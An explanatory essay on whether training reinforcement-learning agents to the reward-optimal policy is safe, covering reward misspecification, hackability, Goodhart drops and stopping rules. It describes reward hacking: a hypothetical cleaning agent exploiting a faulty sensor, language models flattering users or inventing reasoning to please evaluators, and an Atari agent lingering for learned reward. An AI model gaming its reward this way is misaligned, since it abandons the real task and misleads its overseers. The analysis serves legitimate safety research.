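# Whether convergence to the reward-optimal policy is desirable for safety

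## What is the reward-optimal policy, and why might reaching it be dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent takes in its environment, it receives a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used these methods to build strong players of backgammon, Go and StarCraft, and developers of large language models use them to make chatbots more helpful and better at mathematics and code.

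Designers write the reward by hand or train a second model to predict what people would approve of. Either way, the reward only approximates what they want. A policy, or way of behaving, is reward-optimal if no other policy collects more of this reward. Much of the field's engineering effort goes into getting closer to such a policy. One argument in AI safety holds that reaching it would be a mistake, because the behaviour that scores highest on a slightly wrong reward may be behaviour nobody wants. The obvious objection is that stopping training early doesn't make an agent safe.

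### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define one by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. Real agents often see only part of the state, as a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead, which makes learning much harder but changes little in the argument. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and it may specify a single action or a probability for each possible action.

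A policy set running from some starting state produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Chance plays a part in most environments, so the same policy can give different returns on different runs. Researchers therefore rank policies by the average, the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

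Here π is the policy and E is the average over all random outcomes. The reward-optimal policy, or the optimum for short, is a policy with the highest J(π). Several policies may tie. When there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that the discount factor γ serves two purposes. It keeps the return finite when the agent runs forever, and it favors earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy gives more weight to distant consequences. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

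### A cleaning agent

A hypothetical cleaning agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and four actions (tidy, move forward, turn left and turn right). The house never runs out of mess. A dirt sensor in the hall computes the reward, and each step of tidying earns 1. An agent that tidies forever therefore gets a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The sensor has a flaw that makes it register a spotless house when the agent parks directly in front of it. The agent then receives a reward of 10 per step for as long as it stays. Getting there takes five specific steps in the right order, none of which gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 per step forever is worth 100 on arrival. The five-step delay reduces that to 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59, which is more than any other policy achieves.

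The distant reward at the sensor determines the whole optimal policy. The spot in front of the sensor is worth 100, and each step away multiplies the value by 0.9, so the starting point, five steps away, is worth about 59. These values follow from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state under the optimal policy equal to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. Tidying once before leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 59, or about 54, which is less than the 59 from leaving immediately, so the optimal policy never tidies.

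The owner wants tidy rooms. Suppose that a true reward, one that expresses what the owner wants, gives 1 for each step of tidying and 0 for sitting at the sensor. The reward actually used in training is then a proxy for it, and the two disagree badly about some policies:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy for ever | 10 | 10 |
| Take the five steps to the sensor and stay | about 59 | 0 |
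| Reach the sensor by a nine-step detour and stay | about 39 | 0 |
| Roam the house, never tidying and never finding the sensor | 0 | 0 |

The reward-optimal policy in this example is worthless to the owner, whereas a learner that never finds the sensor does the tidying. The example's numbers were chosen to produce this result. Reaching the sensor yields ten times the reward of tidying, and the discount factor γ is high enough for that later reward to matter. If γ were below about 0.63, the sensor would be too remote and tidying would be optimal. A toy example can't show how often real rewards and environments have this structure.

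### The optimum, the trained policy and the agent's aim

Talk of "what the agent will do to maximise its reward" tends to run three things together.

The reward and the environment determine the optimal policy, so it is the same whether or not any agent ever finds it. For the cleaning agent, we can work it out with pencil and paper before training begins.

The policy that training reaches depends on the algorithm, which actions the agent happened to try, how long the run lasted and what the agent's network can represent. If the agent never comes across the sensor during training, it ends up tidying for a return of 10, even though the optimal policy would still earn 59.

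A trained agent's behaviour in training may not show what it aims at, if it aims at anything. Two agents might both tidy all day, one because the sight of mess triggers tidying, and the other because it predicts the sensor's reading and picks whatever raises it, which so far it has only done by tidying. Their actions and rewards in training are identical, so we can't tell them apart from the training record. If both then learn that going to the sensor in the hall raises its reading more than tidying does, the first keeps tidying and the second goes to the hall. Whether training on a reward tends to produce an agent that pursues reward is disputed, since a reward can shape behaviour without becoming the agent's goal.

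A learning algorithm converges to the reward-optimal policy if its policy's shortfall in expected return shrinks towards zero as training continues. Engineers often use "converged" more loosely, for a run whose reward curve has gone flat. The tidying agent's curve is perfectly flat, but its return is 49 points below the optimum. Murphy notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in whatever direction raises expected return, provably reach a *local* optimum for many common kinds of policy, meaning a policy that no small adjustment improves. Tidying everywhere and for ever is a local optimum because an agent slightly more likely to wander off would lose a little tidying reward nearly every time and almost never reach the sensor. Other theorems guarantee convergence to the global optimum, but under conditions that real training may not meet.

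Whether a policy is optimal also depends on the states over which it is judged. Murphy defines the optimal policy as the best on average over a distribution of starting states, while another standard definition requires it to be the best from every state. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its discounted frequency of taking each action in each state, and its expected return depends only on these frequencies. In a state it never reaches, the policy can therefore take any action without changing its expected return. This means a policy can be optimal in the situations that arise in training and behave absurdly in others. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill, although it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, those that never arise in games against experts.

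Now suppose that the cleaning agent's designers train it with the door to the hall shut. The sensor is out of reach, so tidying is the best policy available, and training can converge to it completely. If someone then opens the door, the agent's policy is unchanged but no longer optimal, because the best policy is now to go and sit in the hall. An agent that has converged only on the training distribution therefore still does useful work, while one that has converged over every situation it could meet does none. Anyone who claims that convergence is dangerous or safe needs to specify which kind they mean.

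### The case against convergence

The argument that training should not reach the optimum has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The rewards that designers use in training are misspecified: they rank some policies differently from the true reward.
2. The optimal policy for a misspecified reward exploits the error.
3. Exploiting the error can be catastrophic.
4. Training that converges reaches the optimal policy.
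5. Therefore convergence is undesirable.

Few people dispute that rewards are misspecified. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the errors into three types. A reward may give the right considerations the wrong weights, as when a traffic controller that should balance commute time against hard acceleration penalises the acceleration too little. It may also use different considerations to capture the same concept, or have the wrong scope. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the other forms these errors take in language models under the main training methods. A reward model trained on human judgements reduces many context-dependent preferences to one number, and then rewards easy correlates of approval such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge has its own blind spots. Automatic checkers such as unit tests, which look objective,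 grade the final answer and ignore how the model arrived at it.

Maximisation leads the policy to such errors because it does not distinguish a high proxy score that comes from good work from one that comes from an inflated reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given action in a given state, and measures a policy's misalignment by the average size of that gap over the states and actions the policy visits. For the cleaning agent, the gap is 10 in front of the sensor and 0 everywhere else. The tidying policy never goes in front of the sensor, so its misalignment is zero, while the optimal policy goes there because the proxy reward is inflated.

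The catastrophe in the third premise is usually an extrapolation. Murphy repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent rewarded for making as many paper clips as possible. An optimal agent might convert the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to add constraints such as not killing people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a more modest result about the mistake of rewarding a stepping stone for its own sake. In its three-state example, a parameter ε governs how much time the agent can spend at the real goal. Optimisation produces severe misalignment whenever the proxy reward at the stepping stone exceeds the proxy reward at the remaining state plus ε times the proxy reward at the goal. If ε is 0.01 and the proxy reward is 100 at the goal and 0 at the remaining state, any proxy reward above 1 at the stepping stone is enough. The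 premise is right to say only that catastrophe "can" follow, because some faulty proxies do no such harm. Among the nine in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the one that penalised acceleration too little did not lower the true reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the field largely lacks rigorous answers to questions such as when a proxy is safe to maximise without constraint.

The fourth premise is true by the definition of convergence, but it doesn't establish that any actual training run converges. If all four premises hold, the conclusion is strong. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), a paper on keeping agents from causing side effects, warns that under a misspecified objective even agents trained with "safe" reinforcement learning methods "can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies". On this view, better exploration, longer training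 and larger networks all become dangerous past some point, because each brings the agent closer to a policy its designers should not want it to reach.

### The case against stopping short

The opposing case is that we learn little about an agent from knowing it has not converged. Only one policy, or a few that tie, is optimal. Every other policy falls short, including the one in the last row of the table, which roams the house and cleans nothing. Such incompetence is a nuisance in a cleaning robot and much worse in a system that controls traffic. A reward also contains information about safety. Karwowski and colleagues use a test environment in which the agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff along the bottom edge, and the cliff squares carry penalties. An agent that has learned only part of that reward may walk off the edge. If the proxy is right about the cliff and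 wrong about something minor, stopping early gives up the valuable part to avoid the minor error.

A policy can fall short of the optimum and still exploit the flaw in the reward. The cleaning agent that reaches the sensor by a nine-step detour earns 0.9⁹ × 100, or about 39. That is 20 points below the optimum, but the policy is just as useless to the agent's owner. Stopping short of the optimum protects the owner only if the agent learns to clean before it finds the flaw, and the definition of an unconverged policy doesn't guarantee that order. Wang and colleagues catalogue language models that pad their answers, flatter the user or invent reasoning because the evaluator scores these things well. Explaining this behavior doesn't require assuming that any of these models is optimal for its reward.

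An unconverged agent may also be hard to predict. Engineers can compute the optimal policy in small problems and prove things about it in larger ones. For the cleaning agent, they can find the faulty sensor with a page of arithmetic before anyone switches the robot on, and the owner can then put a guard around the sensor. A half-trained policy, however, depends on chance events in its training run. Murphy points out that the gradient estimates in policy gradient methods can have very high variance, and that a learner which explores by taking random actions at a fixed rate may keep changing course. Two runs of the same training code, stopped after the same amount of training, might produce one agent that tidies and another that roams, in which case tests of the first would be a poor guide to the second.

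The remaining worry concerns agents that are competent and consistent. An agent can fall well short of the optimum for its training reward and still be very good at something else. Suppose the mess in training always consisted of loose objects on the floor, and the agent learned to clear floors. In a new house, it efficiently clears away the owner's papers and the children's half-built model railway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the reward only during training. An agent that was optimal for the proxy in every situation would behave this way only if the proxy rewarded it. Its faults would be the proxy's faults, which designers can study and correct because they have the proxy in front of them. Nobody wrote down the goal that a half-trained agent happened to learn, so its designers may first discover it from the damage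 the agent causes.

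## Why can the best policy for a nearly correct reward be a bad one?

The second premise of the case against convergence was that the optimal policy for a misspecified reward exploits the error. How much the owner loses depends on the kind of error, and for one kind the loss is provably small.

### Small errors everywhere

Suppose that the proxy reward and the true reward differ by at most e for every state and action. A given policy takes the agent through the same states whichever reward we use to score it, so the two scores differ by at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third, and so on. These differences add up to at most e/(1 − γ), so no policy's proxy return can differ from its true return by more than that.

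Now compare the policy that is best for the true reward with the policy that is best for the proxy:

true return of the truly best policy
≤ its proxy return + e/(1 − γ)
≤ proxy return of the proxy's best policy + e/(1 − γ)
≤ true return of the proxy's best policy + 2e/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher on the proxy than the proxy's optimal policy. That policy's true return is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best achievable. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same factor of two while sharpening a standard result on how far a faulty model of an environment can distort predicted returns.

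With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If e, the proxy's largest error per step, is 0.01, the proxy's optimum loses at most 2 of those 100 points. To see how the loss can reach 2, suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and stays there. The true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 per step, but the proxy gives 0.50 in both. The agent has no reason to prefer the better room and may end up with 49 instead of 51. A higher discount factor raises the maximum loss and the maximum return in proportion, so the loss never exceeds a fraction 2e of the maximum return. For a reward this accurate, stopping short of the optimum makes little sense, because it could prevent a loss of at most 2 points, and a half-trained agent can easily lose more than that through incompetence.

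The guarantee covers only errors in the reward. Errors about what happens next reduce the return much more, because they compound. Suppose that designers train the agent in a simulator where a certain state is safe forever, but in the real environment each step there has a 0.5% chance of moving the agent to a state where it never receives reward again. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected return is 100 in the simulator and about 67 in the real environment. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of environments to prove that their bound can't be improved.

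For the cleaning agent, the bound is correct but useless. The proxy overstates the reward by 10 in front of the sensor, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the bound allows a loss of 200 when the best true return is only 10. The proxy is perfect everywhere else in the house, but this doesn't tighten the bound, which is based on the largest error.

### Small errors on average

Designers rarely know the largest error their reward makes, but they can measure how well it fits a sample of situations. Suppose they record an agent moving around the house at random for 10,000 steps, one of which falls in front of the sensor. The average error over the sample is 10/10,000, or 0.001. If the agent tidied on half the steps, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98. The reward is accurate by ordinary standards, but its optimal policy spends every step after the fifth at the one spot where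 the reward is wrong, so the owner's regret (the true return lost compared with the best policy) is total.

A low average error limits the owner's loss only if the sample covers the situations that optimal policies visit. Let K be the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often either optimal policy (the proxy's or the true reward's) visits a situation to how often it appears in the sample. The average error along those policies' paths is then at most K times the average error in the sample, so by the argument above, the loss is at most 2K × (average error in the sample)/(1 − γ). The cleaning agent's optimal policy stays at a spot that makes up one ten-thousandth of the sample, so K is about 10,000 and the bound is 200 again.

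Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove a theorem of this form for a more careful measure of error. Their distance between two rewards, called EPIC, runs from 0 to 1 and ignores differences that can't affect which policy is optimal, such as multiplying every reward by ten. The regret is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ).

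If the size of the true reward is 1, this formula guarantees that the cleaning agent's loss is below 1 only if the distance is below about one in 1.6 million. Sampling every possible transition equally often doesn't solve the problem, because K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a house with a thousand states and four actions, that is 4 million.

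These are upper bounds, so a huge K does not prove that anything goes wrong. As Gleave and colleagues point out, if the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, every policy earns the same and the regret is zero, however bad the reward is. A rare error turns into a disaster because the optimal policy seeks high reward. If the proxy understates the reward in some corner of the house, the error matters only when the agent had a good reason to go there, whereas an overstated reward draws the agent from anywhere within reach. The optimal policy can therefore spend its time in the places where a random sample is most likely to miss the errors.

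Instead of sampling, designers could train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does, but this test can also miss the error. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants. If it can't reach A when deployed, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Good behaviour at the optimum in one environment is evidence that the top of the reward's ranking is correct there, but it reveals very little about the rest of the ranking.

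### Rewards that never mislead

A designer might hope to avoid these problems with a proxy that is crude but never misleading, one that may fail to distinguish some good policies from bad ones but never prefers the bad one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formalise this hope. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

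J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't make a proxy hackable, so a useless reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable with respect to any other reward.

The paper's example is a household robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher on the proxy is at least as good for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A small change in what the owner wants can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same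 proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Even the good proxy, which ignores the kitchen, fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the first policy scores higher on the proxy even though the owner prefers the second.

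The same thing happens with almost any pair of rewards. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and that neither gives every policy the same return. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both, and let the agent toss a biased coin at the start of a run to decide which to follow. As the bias changes, the expected return moves smoothly from worst to best, so under each reward, any other policy is as good as a coin with some bias. Suppose that under the first reward, a certain policy is as good as a coin with a 60% chance of choosing the best policy, but under the second it is only as good as a 40% coin. Then the policy is better than a 50% coin under the first reward and worse under the second, so the pair is hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore match every policy with the same coin, which means they rank all policies identically.

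A policy that tosses a coin at the start has to remember the result, and ordinary policies look only at the current state. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to those by using visit counts, the discounted action frequencies that determine a policy's expected return. The return is the sum of these counts, weighted by the rewards:

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) × F(s,a)

Here F(s,a) is the visit count for action a in state s. If a policy takes every action with nonzero probability, slightly changing those probabilities can shift the counts a little in any direction the environment allows. If two rewards rank these shifts differently and neither reward is constant, some shift raises one reward's weighted sum of counts and lowers the other's. Two rewards are therefore unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

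The theorem still applies when we consider only good policies, because it holds for any set of policies with some volume, and the policies within a fixed distance ε of the optimum form such a set, however small ε is. It also applies when the agent is nearly deterministic but explores a little. A developer who trains almost to the optimum is therefore still choosing among policies that the proxy ranks partly in the wrong order.

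For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided that the policies don't all behave alike. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses the ranking of some two policies. Before any ranking reverses, two policies must tie, and the reward at that point treats them as equal without having reversed any ranking. This argument fails when randomised policies are included, because by the time two policies tie, another policy in between has always changed places already. Even a finite set of policies may allow few such proxies. In an environment with two states and two actions, the four deterministic policies allow 12 rankings that some reward can express, and in each of them only two of the six pairs of policies can be made to tie without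 making all four equal.

The theorem proves much less than the second premise of the case against convergence requires. It shows that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the pair may be obscure, the difference in true return may be tiny, and the optimum may be excellent. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere will usually be hackable, yet its optimum loses at most 2 points in 100. In the household example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is hackable over randomised policies, but its optimum still cleans two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest a looser version that would count a misranked pair only when the true returns differ by more than some threshold.

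### Leaving something out

A stronger conclusion requires assumptions about what the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. The designer's utility rises with every attribute. The attributes share resources, so beyond a certain point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

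If an agent maximises such a proxy and settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If some omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been optimal.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, a total of 16. As optimisation moves resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue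 and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls. At the proxy's optimum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is less than the starting total. Experimenters have since looked for this rise and fall in trained agents.

The loss can be much larger than 6 points out of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum value. The first condition holds, for example, when utility and resource costs are simple sums over the attributes, each attribute always costs at least some minimum amount to raise, and the benefit per unit of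 resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

An example with two attributes, x and y, illustrates the second condition. Utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ (where e is now the constant 2.718…), and limited resources require x + y ≤ 0. When both attributes are 0, utility is −2. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x drives y to its minimum. If that minimum is −5, utility falls to about −148; if it is −10, utility falls to about −22,000. The reward is equally incomplete in both cases, so the difference comes from how much damage is possible.

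This is consistent with the bound for small errors because the error from leaving out y is negligible while y stays near its starting value but grows as the agent pushes y down. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss can't be unbounded, but it can still be close to the maximum possible. The theorem also assumes that the agent can push the proxy as high as possible. An agent that improves revenue a little and then finds no further improvements may stop while the total is still rising, and its designers will conclude that the proxy works.

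Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is an agent that holds the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard, since the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either switch the agent off or give it a new proxy.

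Updating the proxy does not by itself guarantee a good outcome. In the worst case, the agent destroys much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the designer can react, and the best guarantee then comes from switching the agent off immediately. Updating does work if the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy. The designer should then include in the proxy the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, those are revenue and engagement at the start, when each brings 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for the other two. This proxy eventually leads to disaster if it is never changed, but it is the right one until all four attributes reach 5 and bring 0.1 each. The designer has to notice in time that this has happened, so the agent must change the world slowly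 compared with how fast people react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. Under this scheme, the designer replaces each proxy, or stops the agent, before the agent reaches that proxy's optimum.

### Paying for a means

A reward can be wrong because it omits something or, less obviously, because it includes something the designer values only for what it leads to. The three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much damage the second mistake can do when the reward is otherwise perfect.

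The agent starts in a common state, where its reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and reaches the instrumental state, where its reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where its reward is M. After the goal it returns to the common state. A policy's score is its long-run average reward per step. The best policy always tries to move on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, that is only about 0.97, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, so it averages −1.

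Now suppose the proxy reward at the stepping stone is M/20, or 5, instead of −1, and the other rewards are unchanged. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that always moves on collects about 1.03. The optimal policy under the proxy is therefore to stay, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Whether this mistake changes the best policy also depends on the environment. If ε were above 1/19, the agent could reach the goal often enough that the best policy would stay the same.

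This result doesn't contradict the bound for small errors either. When success is measured by average reward per step, the same derivation gives a loss of at most 2e. The proxy's error is 6, so the loss can be at most 12, and it is about 1.97. The error is small relative to the goal's reward of 100, but no policy can collect that reward very often, and the error is more than six times the 0.97 per step that the best policy achieves. Whether a reward is nearly correct therefore depends on how much reward agents can get in the environment, as well as on the reward's range.

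Careful designers can make this kind of mistake too. A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward to their choices. This method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clips, but they also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who sees the agent arrive at the stepping stone may approve because the goal is now one step away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* models such choices using a state's value, which is the reward expected from following a good policy from that state onwards. The learned reward equals this value plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited.

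In the numerical example, the learned reward at the stepping stone is only about 2 below the learned reward at the goal, and about 97 above that in the common state. The policy that is optimal for this learned reward stays at the stepping stone forever. With ε at 0.01, this happens for any goal worth more than about 1.01. The learned reward has the lowest possible training error on the choice data, but its optimal policy is still the worst available. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the assumption about how people choose.

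Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. The paper proves that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, makes it optimal to stay if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. If value makes up a tenth of the mixture, the proof holds for any M above 900 and any ε below 1/30.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a similar failure in experiments that trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent received learned reward for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. The paper also imagines an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, trained with a reward learned from professionals' choices. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure, and the learned reward may include a reward for that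 step. Because a cured patient stops coming, the policy with the highest reward might have patients resist for a minute at a time for years.

An environment is vulnerable when the agent can't return to the rewarding states often and can linger in a state that has high value but gives little reward. The paper proves its theorem only for the three-state example and leaves a general theorem to future work. According to the paper, rewards in real settings will probably seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value.

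Engineers sometimes reward an agent for reaching a means to its goal, to speed up learning. They can do this safely with potential shaping, which EPIC ignores by design because it never changes the optimal policy. Designers attach a number to each state, and the agent gains that number when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. In the three-state example, an agent that received 6 for arriving at the stepping stone and lost 6 on leaving would gain nothing by staying, since it would still lose 1 for each further step there. Designers who add a bonus by hand can subtract it in this way. When a reward comes from people's choices, the bonus is mixed in with everything else they care about, and nobody knows how much to subtract.

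## Do results get worse as training approaches the optimum?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, total utility rises and then falls while the proxy rises throughout. Researchers call a fall in true reward during a rise in proxy reward a Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Developers should stop short of the optimum if trained agents usually follow this curve; otherwise, stopping early mostly forgoes real improvement.

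### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues counted how often results get worse as optimisation pressure rises, using environments small enough to compute policies directly. They scaled the true and proxy rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 on each and the best scores 1. Optimisation pressure ranged from near 0, where the agent acts at random, to near 1, where it follows the optimal policy for the proxy. They used two methods to vary it. The first adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward and shrinks the bonus as the pressure rises. The second makes the agent favour actions with a high optimal return, more strongly at higher pressure. The two methods gave similar results.

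Their measure, the normalised drop height, is the gap between the highest true return at any pressure and the true return at full pressure. An agent whose true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has a drop of 0.2.

The experiments used square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, the cliff grid, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each one, the experimenters drew two random rewards and treated the first as the true reward. They blended it with the second in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to distant from it. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. Of the 30,400 cases, 19.3% showed a drop. In the rest, full pressure gave a true return at least as good as any lower pressure did.

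Most of the drops were small. In follow-up experiments on random environments, the fitted average drop ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. Drops were larger, and the peak came earlier, when the proxy was further from the true reward. Drops were also slightly larger at high discount factors. The number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3% figure is for randomly drawn rewards, but designers don't make mistakes at random. They could do much worse than a random blend if they forget something important, or better if they are careful. The experiment does show that the drop can occur without special construction and is far from inevitable.

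### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Together these points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A policy's return is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward has a direction in which the return rises steadily. The angle between two rewards' directions, ignoring any components that no policy can affect, measures how much the rewards disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

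Suppose training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward, and the true return also rises if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can't move past it. The proxy return then rises fastest along the projection of the proxy reward onto that face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true return.

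A walker in a walled field wants to travel 60° east of north, but her instructions are to get as far north as possible. Walking 10 metres north takes her 5 metres in the direction she wants. Then she meets a wall that runs almost east to west, with its western end slightly further north, at a slope of 10°. She can now get further north only by following the wall west. Each metre along it takes her 0.17 metres further north but sets her back 0.77 metres in the direction she wants, so after about 6.5 metres she has lost the 5 metres she gained.

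A steeper wall, sloping at 70° for example, would have done no harm, because she would still have moved 0.17 metres in the right direction for each metre she walked along it. In general, the true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the face.

A path to the optimum may meet many faces, which divide it into segments. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. The angle between the path and the proxy's direction therefore never narrows, and the wider it gets, the more likely the path is to run against the true reward. This is a reason to distrust the last stretch before the optimum more than the first. The proof covers steepest ascent through visit counts, whereas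 real algorithms adjust the weights of a neural network. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to take a roughly similar path, but they don't prove it.

### A stopping rule and its price

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A step from policy A to policy B can't lower the true return, whichever reward within that angle is the true one, as long as

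(proxy return of B − proxy return of A) / (distance from A to B) ≥ sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

The distance is measured between the two policies' visit counts, and the size is the length of the proxy's reward vector, again ignoring components that no policy can affect. The designer stops at the first step that fails the test. For the walker, the size is 1 and sin 60° is about 0.87. Each metre she walks north gains 1 metre of northing, which passes. Each metre along the wall gains only 0.17 metres, which fails, so she stops at the wall and keeps her 5 metres.

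The rule guarantees that the true return never falls on the way to the stopping point. If the gains per unit of distance shrink along the path, as they do under steepest ascent, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. In the experiments, the rule eliminated every drop in true return.

The rule also gave up a lot of true reward. If the wall sloped the other way, with its eastern end further north, following it would still gain only 0.17 metres of northing per metre. The walker would still stop, although each further metre would have taken her 0.94 metres in the direction she wanted. The test uses only the proxy and θ, so it gives the same answer for both walls. On average, the rule lost about 44% of the true reward in the cliff environment, 30% to 41% in the other grids, 20% in the trees and 10% in the random environments. In a quarter of the cliff cases, the loss was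 above 71%. In the random environments, the typical loss was close to zero, and the average came from a minority of bad cases.

Stopping early could not have helped in the four-fifths of cases without a drop. In the rest, the line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to their results implies that the rule helped, on average, only when the drop was larger than about a fifth of the full range. The fit is loose, so this threshold is a rough estimate.

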